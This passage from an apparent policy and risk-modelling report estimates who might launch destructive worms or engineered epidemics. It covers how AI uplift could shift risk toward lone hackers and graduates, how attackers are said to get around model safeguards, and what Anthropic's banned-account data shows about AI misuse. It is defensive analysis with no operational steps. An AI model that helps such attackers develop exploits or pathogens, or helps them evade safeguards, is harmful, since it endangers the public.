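| North Korea (TA4) | 1 | 2017 | WannaCry |
| Russia (TA5) | 1 | 2017 | NotPetya |

Only four of the 17 wiped, encrypted or corrupted data. Most of the others clogged networks, disabled security software or took over machines to send spam and flood websites. So the 17 are good evidence that people will release disruptive worms, but weaker evidence that the same people would destroy data.

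Four of the attackers clearly wanted money, and two more may have. Four may have wanted widespread destruction, and two clearly aimed at a narrow target. The people who wrote ILOVEYOU and Sasser may have wanted to prove their skill. The motive behind five worms is unknown, but Halstead and Righetti doubt it was money because they see no obvious way those worms could have earned any.

The damage figures are unreliable. One of the dataset's sources puts the cost of the Melissa worm above $1 billion, while the worm's author admitted in a plea agreement to causing over $80 million in damage. Halstead and Righetti say they have found no reason to think such exaggeration changed over time, but in their appendix they trace many of the largest estimates from before 2005 to a single security firm that critics accused of inflating them. If those estimates are too high, some early worms do not belong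 in the dataset, and the decline after 2005 was less steep than it looks.

The decline itself is probably real. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million systems, whatever it cost. Microsoft later improved its email filters and made automatic updates the default for Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%.

### Criminal groups

A worm can reach far more victims than a gang could attack one by one. For a gang that wants money, this reach is also the main drawback, because it attracts attention. The Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million systems and drew so much attention that the Ukrainian group behind it never used it for a major attack.

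Many gangs also depend on their host government to leave them alone. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on the Colonial Pipeline fuel network caused a diplomatic incident with the United States. A worm could cause a similar incident and could also infect companies in the gang's host country.

Mass attacks can also bring low returns, because a gang that infects thousands of small victims has to negotiate with each of them. WannaCry encrypted files on about 230,000 systems, but its payment addresses received only $250,000, or little more than $1 per system, partly because of mistakes in its code. By comparison, North Korea stole $81 million in one targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank.

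Most gangs have strong reasons to avoid destructive worms, but a single exception is enough to cause an attack. According to Krebs on Security's *‘CanisterWorm’ Springs Wiper Attack Targeting Iran* (2026), an extortion group called TeamPCP released a worm in March 2026 that spread through poorly secured cloud services. It was designed to wipe data on machines that used Iran's time zone or had Farsi as their default language. A researcher who studied the worm could not tell whether it had destroyed anything, and thought the group might only want attention.

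Halstead and Righetti knew of no criminal group that had released a worm expecting it to cause damage on the scale of a country. TeamPCP may be the first, although its worm was active only briefly and the group relied on well-known techniques. The group's behaviour is hard to explain by profit alone. Some gang members enjoy showing off, as hobbyists do, so a modeller who treats every gang as a careful business will underestimate the chance of an attack.

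### Terrorist organisations

Terrorist organisations want to attract publicity and spread fear, and they already have reliable ways to do both. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Having these weapons gives terrorist organisations less reason to adopt a new one, which would also be hard to test in secret.

Supporters' reactions are a further restraint. CSIS argues that even Islamic State would not want large numbers of its own supporters to suffer. The same applies to a computer worm as to a biological virus, since either could spread to the people the group claims to defend. CSIS considers cults and nihilists more dangerous in this respect because they have no such supporters.

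No terrorist organisation is known to have released a major worm. Halstead and Righetti think a terrorist organisation would probably have claimed credit if it had released any of the unattributed worms, which is plausible for groups that seek publicity. However, they are unsure whether any terrorist organisation had the necessary skills at the time. If none did, the absence of attacks is weak evidence about whether these groups were willing to attack.

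Research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons gives some idea of which organisations are more willing to pursue them. Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012), in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, found that terrorist organisations were more likely to pursue such weapons if they had alliances with other groups and were based in authoritarian countries with fairly strong links to the wider world. They found no significant relationship between religious ideology and pursuit. *Breaking taboos*, a study of 140 insurgent organisations from 1998 to 2012, found that pursuit was rare but more likely among organisations that attacked cultural sites.

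These results suggest that a group's past conduct and connections may be a better guide to its willingness than its ideology is. START found that lethal, well-connected organisations in wealthy countries were the most likely to pursue these weapons, but the same factors did not necessarily predict which ones could acquire them.

CSIS expects terrorist organisations to adopt AI as they adopted social media, by using commercial products once these are common. Islamic State's branch in Khorasan has reportedly run AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023. CSIS expects the largest effects in propaganda, recruitment and fraud, and a modest increase in the competence of less skilled attackers. It cites an Indian charge sheet that reportedly accuses the main suspect in a 2025 bombing in Delhi of using YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosive devices.

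Some groups may be adopting AI faster than others. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes research by Antonia Juelich, who interviewed former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, mostly in 2023 and 2024. She argues that AI is becoming a capability for the whole organisation rather than only a propaganda tool.

This is consistent with CSIS's argument about weapons. A chatbot is cheap, and a group can stop using it if it proves useless, but a group whose weapons programme fails may lose money, members and secrecy. Modellers should therefore estimate a group's willingness to use AI separately from its willingness to attempt a new kind of attack.

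An organisation's leaders can also intend to attack for many years without doing so. Harmouch (2026), in *The Washington Quarterly*, points to strategic intent among al-Qaeda's senior leaders and argues that conditions for acquiring weapons of mass destruction are now far more permissive.

### States

Most states have little reason to cause indiscriminate damage. A worm could provoke retaliation and hurt the attacker and its allies. It would also use up tools that the state could otherwise keep for espionage, which other governments tolerate far more than destruction.

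NotPetya shows that a state can lose control of a worm it releases. Russia designed it to damage Ukraine during their conflict, but it spread abroad through companies with Ukrainian offices and hit many Russian firms. Halstead and Righetti know of no worm that Russia has released since.

Russia has continued to destroy data by other means. The security company ESET investigated more than ten destructive incidents in 2025 that it attributed to Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, and almost all were in Ukraine (*Russian Sandworm group attacks energy company in Poland with DynoWiper*, 2026). In one case, the attackers spent two months inside a company's network before they wiped its systems (The Insider, *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion*).

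War seems to make a state more willing to destroy data, but not necessarily with a worm. Ankura (2026) reported data-wiping operations in Iran's war with the US and Israel, but warned that reports of their effects might be exaggerated. A modeller who used all such incidents to estimate states' willingness to release a worm would greatly overestimate it.

States also value deniability. CSIS expects state sponsors of terrorism to prefer limited actions that they can deny, and to hesitate before giving advanced AI to groups they do not fully control. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, probably to make the attack look like the work of criminals, although victims could not recover their data by paying. The United States still charged six Russian officers in 2020 over a series of operations that included NotPetya.

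North Korea has less to lose by attacking than most states because it is already under heavy sanctions and has few systems connected to the internet. It also needs the money. The main restraint may be the risk to China, which accounts for most of its trade.

### Willingness at the five levels

Halstead and Righetti define willingness as the probability that, over a year, at least one actor in a class would be willing to launch a data-damaging worm if it could. They compared their estimates with those of four cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters.

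| Level | Halstead and Righetti (90% range) | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1: hobbyists | 99% (98–100%) | 90% | 99% |
| TA2: individual professionals | 85% (70–100%) | 85% | 99% |
| TA3: organised groups | 4% (2–5%) | 60% | 90% |
| TA4: some leading cyber states | 4% (2–5%) | 57% | 18% |
| TA5: the most capable states | 3% (1–5%) | 35% | 5% |

The three sets of estimates agree about individuals but differ widely about organisations. For TA3, the median superforecaster's figure is more than 20 times that of Halstead and Righetti. Answers from individual respondents varied even more, from close to 0% to over 60% at every level. Halstead and Righetti have low confidence in their figures for TA3, TA4 and TA5, and their reasoning is open to challenge.

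**TA1 and TA2.** Halstead and Righetti count four to nine destructive worms by individuals between 1998 and 2005, which they convert to one every 0.7 to 1.5 years. If attacks came at random at that rate, 49% to 76% of years would have at least one. Their higher figures depend on the size of the classes, but are still reasonable because the dataset leaves out every worm that failed to spread widely.

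**TA3.** One of their arguments for the 4% estimate is that there are 10 to 100 times as many individual hackers as organised groups. If both had the same motives, this would imply a TA3 risk of about 2–17% a year. But their table lists about a million hobbyists and 100 to 1,000 organised groups, a ratio of at least 1,000. If a million hobbyists together launched one attack a year, 1,000 groups with the same motives would launch one every 1,000 years. The true ratio around 2000 may have been smaller, and a group contains several people who might want to attack, but the argument still gives little support for 4%.

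The TA4 estimate is based on the assumption that North Korea could have launched a major worm at any time from 1998 to 2009, and on the fact that it did not. The estimate's upper bound is one attack in those 12 years, or about 8% a year. This bound is too low, because a state with a 20% chance of attacking each year would still have about a 7% chance of going 12 years without an attack.

For TA5, one attack (NotPetya) in 26 years gives a rate of about 4% a year. As a second approach, Halstead and Righetti multiply a 0.4–4% yearly chance of war between two TA5 states by a 20–50% chance that one of them would then use a worm, which gives 0.1–2%. This calculation leaves out wars against weaker states, even though NotPetya came from such a conflict. Russia and the United States have both fought such wars in 2026. A better calculation would include them, with a much lower chance of a worm in each.

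### The number of actors behind each estimate

If every actor in a class has the same independent chance *w* of being willing, and the class has *n* members, the chance *W* that at least one is willing is

W = 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

The term (1 − w)ⁿ is the chance that every member is unwilling. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents only for *W*. Rearranging the formula gives the willingness of a single actor:

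w = 1 − (1 − W)^(1/n)

The table below applies this to the three sets of estimates, using Halstead and Righetti's rough numbers of actors.

| Level | Number of actors | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 1 million | 0.0005% | 0.0002% | 0.0005% |
| TA2 | 10,000–100,000 | 0.002–0.02% | 0.002–0.02% | 0.005–0.05% |
| TA3 | 100–1,000 | 0.004–0.04% | 0.09–0.9% | 0.2–2% |
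| TA4 | 10–50 | 0.08–0.4% | 2–8% | 0.4–2% |
| TA5 | 5 | 0.6% | 8% | 1% |

Halstead and Righetti conclude that willingness to attack falls as actors become more sophisticated, but this is true only of whole classes of actors. By their figures, a leading state would be more than 1,000 times as likely as a given hobbyist to be willing, and hobbyists look more dangerous only because there are so many of them.

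A modeller who doesn't know *n*, the number of actors in a class, cannot update an estimate when the class grows. If the number of TA3 groups doubled, Halstead and Righetti's 4% would rise to about 8%, and the superforecasters' 90% would rise to 99%.

The missing number also causes problems when only some members of a class are capable. Suppose that a quarter of TA2 hackers could launch a worm, and that the chance of at least one willing hacker in the class is 85%. A quarter of the class is still thousands of people, and the chance that at least one of them is willing is 1 − 0.15^0.25, or 38%. Multiplying 85% by a quarter gives only 21%. With the superforecasters' 99%, the two methods give 68% and 25%.

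The multiplication is correct only if the members of a class are either all capable or all incapable, and 25% is the chance that all are capable. Halstead and Righetti assume equal capability within a class, but their AI scenario supposes that a quarter of TA2 hackers gain the key skill. A separate count of actors, which they now think might have been preferable, would let a modeller handle both cases.

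### When actors' decisions are linked

The formula also fails if actors respond to the same events. A war can make several states more willing to attack at the same time, and a wave of arrests can discourage many gangs.

Suppose that each of 30 states has a 0.1% chance of being willing to attack in an ordinary year, but a 10% chance in one year out of ten, when a major war breaks out. The average is 1.09%, and putting that into the formula gives a 28% chance each year that at least one state is willing. The correct chance is about 3% in an ordinary year and 96% in a war year, which averages 12% over the decade. The expected number of willing states is the same either way, about one every three years, but most of them appear together in war years, which have an average of three each.

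Treating actors' linked decisions to attack as independent overstates how many years have an attack and understates how many attacks happen in a bad year. A modeller can avoid this by estimating willingness to attack separately for war and peace, then weighting the results by how likely war and peace are.

Major worms have already clustered in this way. Halstead and Righetti use two attacks since 2009 to estimate a risk of about 13% a year. Both attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, came within seven weeks of each other in 2017, after the Shadow Brokers leak gave North Korea and Russia the same tools. Only one of the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, or 6%, had a major worm. Their model counts only the first worm in a year, so for 2017 it would include WannaCry, which they estimate cost about $1 billion, and leave out NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion.

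## How AI changes which actors matter most

AI helps some attackers more than others, so it can change which kind accounts for most of the risk. If an attack becomes easy enough, thousands of amateurs may together be more dangerous than a few governments, even though each amateur will probably fail.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple model to compare biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments as sources of biological risk. The model gives each actor a single number, *x*, for its overall power. Power follows a power law, so each tenfold rise in power divides the number of actors by the same factor, such as a hundred.

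An attack is a chain of *N* steps, and the attacker has to succeed at every one. The chance that an actor passes one step is

p(x) = 0.5 + 0.5 tanh[g(x − x₀)]

The function tanh rises along an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so *p* rises from 0 to 1. An actor with power x₀ has an even chance of passing a step, and *g* sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of passing all of them is p(x) to the power of *N*, and

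Successful actors = number of actors × p(x)^N

The table below applies this to three invented kinds of actor, with x₀ = 10 and g = 0.15, assuming that all of them try.

| Steps | Weak (power 1): 1,000,000 actors, 6.3% chance per step | Middling (power 10): 10,000 actors, 50% per step | Strong (power 100): 100 actors, almost 100% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63,000 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 100 |
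| 3 | 250 | 1,250 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 | 313 | 100 |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 10 | 100 |

Weak actors account for most successes when the attack takes one or two steps, middling actors when it takes three to six, and strong actors when it takes seven or more. For any two groups, the weaker one produces more successes if

(number of weak actors ÷ number of strong actors) > (strong actor's chance per step ÷ weak actor's chance per step)^N

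In the example, weak actors outnumber strong ones by 10,000 to 1, but a strong actor is 16 times as likely to pass each step. Since 16³ is about 4,000 and 16⁴ is about 65,000, the weak group has more expected successes than the strong group when there are up to three steps, and fewer when there are four or more.

*Who Should We Fear More* concludes that, in general, a biological attack would probably come from a powerful actor, although weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps an attack requires falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

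AI could shorten the chain by doing a step for the attacker, or it could make each step easier. Suppose it halves x₀, the power needed for an even chance, in a five-step attack. The number of successful weak actors rises from 1 to about 665 and the number of middling ones from 313 to about 3,650, while the number of strong ones stays at 100. The middling group gains the most successful actors, although the number in the weak group grows by the largest factor, so a modeller who compared only amateurs with governments would miss most of the added risk.

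These calculations leave out willingness to attack. If strong and weak actors differ in willingness, the balance moves towards the more willing group.

### When one step is much harder than the rest

In practice, steps differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest one mainly determines who can succeed. Suppose an amateur has a 90% chance at each of four steps and a 0.1% chance at the fifth. Their chance of passing all five is about 0.07%. If AI made the first four steps certain, the overall chance would rise only to 0.1%. If AI instead raised the chance at the fifth step to 1%, it would rise tenfold.

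To cause a global catastrophe, a new biological agent would have to spread widely. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out whether it would do so is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. Spread depends mostly on the world outside the laboratory, so predicting it requires data about that world, which even a superintelligent AI could not work out from the agent's design. Montague concludes that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could succeed.

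Montague also presents the 2020 paper as an argument that graduate students and biohackers, as a class, account for most of the danger, but in the paper that result holds only for short chains.

The argument about the hardest step is plausible for new agents, but the size of the gap is Montague's judgment, not a measurement. The argument also applies less directly to known viruses, the subject of Righetti's main AI scenario. Montague considers known agents less threatening for a different reason, because defenders already understand them.

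The disagreement affects what governments should do. If only large programmes can succeed, intelligence agencies can look for their staff, sites and spending, as Montague recommends. If AI enables many individuals to carry out the attack, few will leave traces that large, and controls on access to materials and AI models become more important. Sandberg and Nelson recommend keeping the steps difficult and hard to bypass.

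### From PhDs to graduates

Righetti's AI scenario raises the share of STEM graduates who could make a virus by ten percentage points. It assumes that a panel of experts would judge the AI system's attack plans "satisfactory" and that nobody adds further safeguards. The table gives Righetti's results and the median answers of the 11 reviewers, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| | Baseline | AI scenario |
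|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers: chance of an epidemic per year | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Reviewers: deaths per year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The baseline and AI probabilities depend on the same uncertain inputs, such as the radicalisation rates, which move both up or down together. The sevenfold increase is therefore less uncertain than either probability, and the overlap between their intervals does not mean that AI might make no difference.

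Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, which counts as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 additional deaths, or about $50 billion at the same value per death. However, Righetti's 14,000 looks like a median, because 1.05% of the 2.5 million deaths assumed for an epidemic is about 26,000. The average is probably higher, and it is the figure a company should compare with a threshold for expected harm.

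The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people come from groups with low radicalisation rates. Righetti does not report each group's share of the risk, but multiplying the point estimates in the summary table approximates it.

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | STEM bachelor's degrees | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success rate, baseline → AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
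| Radicalisation rate per million, baseline → AI | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable people, baseline → AI | 20,100 → 40,200 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 |
| Expected attacks per year, baseline → AI | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |
| Share of expected attacks, baseline → AI | 69.6% → 17.5% | 22.8% → 63.3% | 7.6% → 19.2% |

For the PhDs at baseline, 150,000 people × 20% × 67% gives 20,100 who could succeed, and a rate of 0.3 per million of those gives 0.0060 attacks a year. These totals are higher than Righetti's simulated medians. The summary table's rates also differ slightly from the detailed ones, under which the PhDs' baseline share is about three-quarters. Neither difference affects the main result, which is that the PhDs' share falls from about 70% to 17.5% even though the number of attacks expected from them doubles.

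The model has 133 STEM graduates for every PhD. At baseline, a PhD is 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, twice as likely to get past the operational obstacles and ten times as willing to attack, which makes a PhD about 400 times as dangerous as a graduate. PhDs therefore produce more attacks than graduates, even though there are far fewer of them. In the AI scenario, the PhD's advantage falls to about 3.6 times in the laboratory and five times in willingness. A PhD is then about 37 times as dangerous as a graduate, so 133 graduates produce 3.6 times as many attacks as one PhD.

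Almost half of the increase in attacks depends on Righetti's assumption that AI doubles the radicalisation rate of the two groups without doctorates. If their rates stayed the same, expected attacks would rise 4.7-fold instead of 7.9-fold, and PhDs would account for 30% of them instead of 17.5%. Little direct evidence supports the doubling, so the two shares are about equally defensible.

If PhDs were no more willing than STEM graduates are at baseline, graduates would be the larger source of risk even without AI, and the PhDs' share would fall from about 19% to 2%.

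The operational success rates stay at 67% and 33% in the AI scenario, even though the AI system also helps with planning. This could still be reasonable, since people who succeed in the laboratory only because of AI are probably less skilled and determined than those who would have succeeded alone. Without help, they would probably do worse against real-world obstacles too.

At baseline, a perfect check on 150,000 PhDs would remove about 70% of the risk from lone actors, but in the AI scenario it would remove less than a fifth. A small fraction of the graduates would then cause as many attacks as the PhDs do at baseline. Checks on who may use an AI model's biological abilities would cover the newly capable people directly, because those people depend on the model.

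Righetti also considers a scenario in which AI helps discover dangerous viruses, which raises the estimate from 14,000 deaths a year to 50,000, with an interval from 3,000 to 984,000. Montague's objection applies most strongly to this scenario, because much of the additional risk would disappear if AI could not supply the missing real-world data.

These figures all compare one group of lone actors with another, so they cannot show whether lone actors matter more than organisations or states. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, ranks non-state actors above state programmes because AI could widen access. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the 2020 model, who have the opposite concern. They argue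 that attention to a "lone wolf virus terrorist" has left threats from states and terrorist groups under-examined.

The two positions are compatible because AI may add more risk through individuals while states remain the larger risk overall. Without a comparable model for states, nobody can say which source of risk is larger, and the level of detail in Righetti's model should not count as evidence that lone actors matter most.

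### Lone hackers and destructive worms

The hardest step in the worm model is developing what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", which works against widely used software, spreads without user action, and gives the attacker a high level of remote control. Experts and superforecasters broadly agreed that this is much harder than the other tasks in building a worm, often by a factor of ten or more.

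The AI scenario removes this obstacle for some hackers in the middle of the scale. With AI, a quarter of TA2 hackers can develop an elite exploit in three months. The scenario assumes by default that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards.

Expected damage from the first major worm of the year then rises by roughly $1–10 billion, with wide intervals. Halstead and Righetti also had respondents estimate the total risk without splitting it into factors. The median chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and median total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Respondents agreed much more about the overall scale of the risk than about who would cause it. They disagreed most about how willing states are and how capable the middle levels are.

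The table uses willingness estimates from the same survey to compare the chance of an attack by TA2 hackers with the chance of an attack by organised groups and states (TA3 to TA5). It assumes that a quarter of the hackers are capable. For the organised groups and states, it assumes that all are capable, which gives the highest possible chance of an attack.

| Source of the willingness estimates | TA2, a quarter capable | TA3 to TA5 together, all capable |
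|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti | 21% | 11% |
| Median expert | 21% | 89% |
| Median superforecaster | 25% | 92% |

For example, Halstead and Righetti's figures for organised groups and states are 4%, 4% and 3%, so their combined probability is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.97, or about 11%. On their figures, AI would make lone hackers (TA2) a more likely source of a destructive worm than all criminal groups, terrorist organisations and states combined. This is true even though the calculation treats TA2 as a single group that is either willing and capable or not, which understates the chance that one of thousands of hackers attacks.

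On the other two sets of figures, the answer depends on how many organised groups could develop an elite exploit. Lone hackers might still matter most if few groups could, but if many could, the groups would already be the main danger without AI. Better evidence about criminal groups would help more than another survey about hobbyists, whom everyone expects to be willing.

A lone hacker with an elite exploit might cause as much damage as a state, because a worm spreads by itself. Halstead and Righetti estimate that modest changes to the code of WannaCry or NotPetya could have raised the damage to around $100 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its code contained an accidental off switch. Espionage is different, because an attacker with more staff can collect and use more information.

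The median respondent expected safeguards and restricted access to reduce the risk compared with an unrestricted release. They thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, while sophisticated ones could get around them. That limitation may be acceptable in this scenario because most of the newly capable attackers are only moderately skilled. But the benefit could be temporary if someone later releases an equally capable model that anyone can download.

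The survey ended in January 2026, and its timing estimates are already out of date. The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. AI models then became much better at developing exploits, starting with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Halstead and Righetti did not think AI had met their threshold when they published, because no such model was publicly available without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that such a model would meet it if anyone could download it without safeguards.

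### Why SaferAI found no consistent pattern

Across SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. In some scenarios AI increased risk mainly by adding actors or attempts, and in others mainly by raising the probability of success or the damage.

This does not contradict GovAI's results. GovAI assumed from the start of its scenarios that AI substantially helps STEM graduates and moderately skilled hackers, so it follows almost directly that these groups become more important. SaferAI instead started with scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

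SaferAI's method makes fewer assumptions about who benefits, but its evidence on this question is weak. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. For the others, SaferAI used language models simulating experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The comparison between levels therefore rests largely on estimates by language models.

Those estimates were close to the human ones for probabilities of success but often much lower for quantities, including the number of actors and attempts. If the same bias affected the other scenarios, the models underestimated how many new attackers AI would bring in, and so may have underestimated its effect on crowded lower levels. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

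The OC1 scenario is phishing and the OC5 scenario is espionage, so a difference in uplift between them could come from the attack, the target or the actor. A fair test would give attackers at several levels the same AI system and the same task.

### Barriers that AI leaves in place

The human experts' estimates varied far more for quantities than for probabilities. Ransomware is an example of why the number of new attackers is so hard to predict. A new affiliate needs more than technical skill, because the operator who rents out the ransomware has to trust the affiliate not to cheat or work for the police, and might ask for a deposit or a recommendation from another criminal.

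Suppose AI gives 1,000 more hackers the skills of an affiliate, but operators trust only 20 newcomers a year. The number of affiliates then rises by only 20 a year. Existing gangs already have that trust, so they can use the same AI system to launch more attacks immediately.

The need to win an operator's trust may not remain a barrier, because a hacker who can write ransomware with AI no longer has to rent it. The hacker would still have to collect and launder the ransom, and persuade victims that paying will get their files back, which is easier for a gang with a known name. AI therefore seems likely to help existing gangs first and newcomers later, but the available estimates are too uncertain to show how large either effect would be.

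Much of the difficulty with biological weapons is their limited usefulness. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, a Second Thoughts article based on conversations with practitioners, points out that an attacker cannot time or aim a virus. A government that vaccinated its own population first would struggle to keep the programme secret. AI advice does not make such a weapon more useful to a state or organisation with a definite political aim.

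That restraint is weaker for the few people who want indiscriminate harm, so AI could shift the risk towards them even if most other actors stay uninterested. Second Thoughts also predicts that near-term AI will change the difficulty of making biological weapons less than many people think. The article is relevant to both terms of the model, because few actors will pursue a weapon that remains hard to make and of little use.

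### Whether tiers of people and money still work

AI agents that do skilled work at low cost weaken the link between resources and ability on which RAND's operational capacity levels depend.

Suppose testers build a simulated network like that of a well-defended company, and an AI agent takes it over without human help. The agent finds and uses a flaw that nobody knew about, and the run costs $200.

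This would be an OC1 operation by cost alone, because RAND's limit for an amateur is $1,000. RAND's experts gave an OC1 operation at most a 20% chance of finding and using such a flaw, and an OC3 operation a 60–80% chance. An attack that achieved a professional team's results on an amateur's budget would not fit either level.

A modeller would also have to check the conditions of such a test. If the testers turned off the model's safeguards and nobody defended the network, the task would be easier than a real attack. The $200 would also exclude what a criminal would have to spend to get an unrestricted model, hide the attack and make money from it. So an amateur with $200 might still be unable to break into a comparable company.

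An OC3 operation needs about 1,000 person-days of work. If an AI agent could do the equivalent of one skilled person-day for a hypothetical $10, the labour would cost $10,000, which is the budget limit for OC2. Based on GovAI's counts of TA2 hackers and TA3 groups, between ten and 1,000 times as many actors could then afford that labour.

Higher levels also depend on things that AI labour does not replace, such as a state's legal cover and the access it has built up over decades. A lone hacker with thousands of AI agents would have neither. AI could therefore make OC1, OC2 and OC3 harder to tell apart while leaving a clearer gap between private attackers and leading states.

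To account for AI, modellers can either keep classes based on people and money and raise the success rates of actors who use AI, or define classes by what actors can achieve and move some actors into a higher class. The first approach makes it easier to keep a stable count of actors. The second is more useful to a company choosing its defences, because the company needs to know what an attacker can do, regardless of how many people the attacker has.

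Moving actors into a more capable class and raising the average chance of success in their original class give the same total if the modeller applies either method consistently. Suppose 10,000 hackers each have a 1% chance of success, 500 gangs each have a 40% chance, and each actor tries once. If AI raises a tenth of the hackers to the gangs' level, moving those 1,000 hackers into the gangs' class gives 9,000 × 1% + 1,500 × 40%, or 690 successes. Leaving them in their original class raises its average chance to 4.9%, and 10,000 × 4.9% + 500 × 40% is also 690. A modeller who moved the 1,000 hackers and also used the higher average for the remaining 9,000 would count the same improvement twice and get 1,041 successes, about 50% too many.

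## How the estimates can be checked

The kinds of attack these models describe are rare, and some have never happened, so a modeller cannot check an estimate just by comparing it with the number of attacks over the next year. Modellers can use weaker checks: data from AI companies, which see some of the people who try to misuse their systems; other estimators' answers to the same questions; and the results of some old forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

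### What banned accounts show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study excluded banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of hackers' methods that SaferAI also used.

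Each account received a score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, signals from threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the AI model could enable the harm requested, and how much the interface lets a user automate |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by automated classifiers and investigators |

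Anthropic's model Claude graded technical skill from the user's prompts and tool use. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

The score adds threat, vulnerability and impact, whereas the usual risk equation multiplies them. An account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact scores 60, but multiplication would give zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition to catch cases such as a user who has built working malware but has no known victim. They accept that the score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed. A modeller cannot treat the rise from 33.5% to 56.1% as a rise in the probability of success.

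Better detection, rather than a change in attackers, may explain the rise. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk accounts were active in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches 400 of the low-risk accounts and 200 of the higher-risk ones, so 33% of its sample is higher-risk. In the second half, it again catches 400 low-risk accounts but 510 higher-risk ones, so the share rises to 56%. In this example, better detection alone produces the whole increase. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed.

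They also point to a change in what users asked for. Requests about finding accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and those about automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests to develop tools fell by 12%. This supports the view that some attackers had moved from preparing attacks to carrying them out. But the same improvement in detection could have made such requests easier to spot.

Future samples will be harder to compare because Anthropic has since adjusted its detection to look for the behaviour associated with high scores. If this works, high-scoring accounts will make up a larger share of the accounts it bans, even if attackers behave the same way as before.

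### Why bans do not give a population

Guru and colleagues list growth in the number of actors using AI for cyber operations among their main findings. Their evidence is a change in the mix of accounts, which could occur while the number of actors stayed the same or fell. To get from bans to people, a modeller would need two more figures:

Banned accounts = actors using the service × accounts per actor × share of accounts detected

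A company that bans 800 accounts might have caught 80% of the accounts held by 1,000 people with one account each, or 4% of those held by 10,000 people with two each. The company knows only the number of bans, so it can't tell which is true.

The study counts each of its 832 banned accounts as one actor, but one person can open several accounts, and a group can share one. The number of people could therefore be lower or higher than the number of bans. Some banned users may also be harmless. Respondents to GovAI's worm survey pointed out that malicious users are hard to tell apart from legitimate security researchers.

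Detection is also selective, because careless users are probably easier to catch than those who split a task across accounts or disguise its purpose. Anyone who uses another company's model, or runs a downloaded model on their own computer, does not appear in Anthropic's data. For these reasons the 832 accounts neither support nor contradict GovAI's estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers.

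Two companies could better estimate the number of actors by comparing their ban lists, as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked animals in the next. If one company banned 800 people, another banned 500, and 40 were on both lists, the estimate would be 800 × 500 ÷ 40, or 10,000 people. This assumes that being caught by one company makes a person neither more nor less likely to be caught by the other. Both companies would probably catch careless people, which would make the estimate too low. The companies would also have to match identities across accounts that their owners had tried to disguise.

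Bans are more useful for checking how attackers use AI. SaferAI's models suggest that AI helps most with three stages of an attack: getting in, running malicious code, and causing the final damage. In Anthropic's data, avoiding detection was the most common category, appearing in 84.4% of accounts. Causing the final damage made up only 2.8% of recorded actions.

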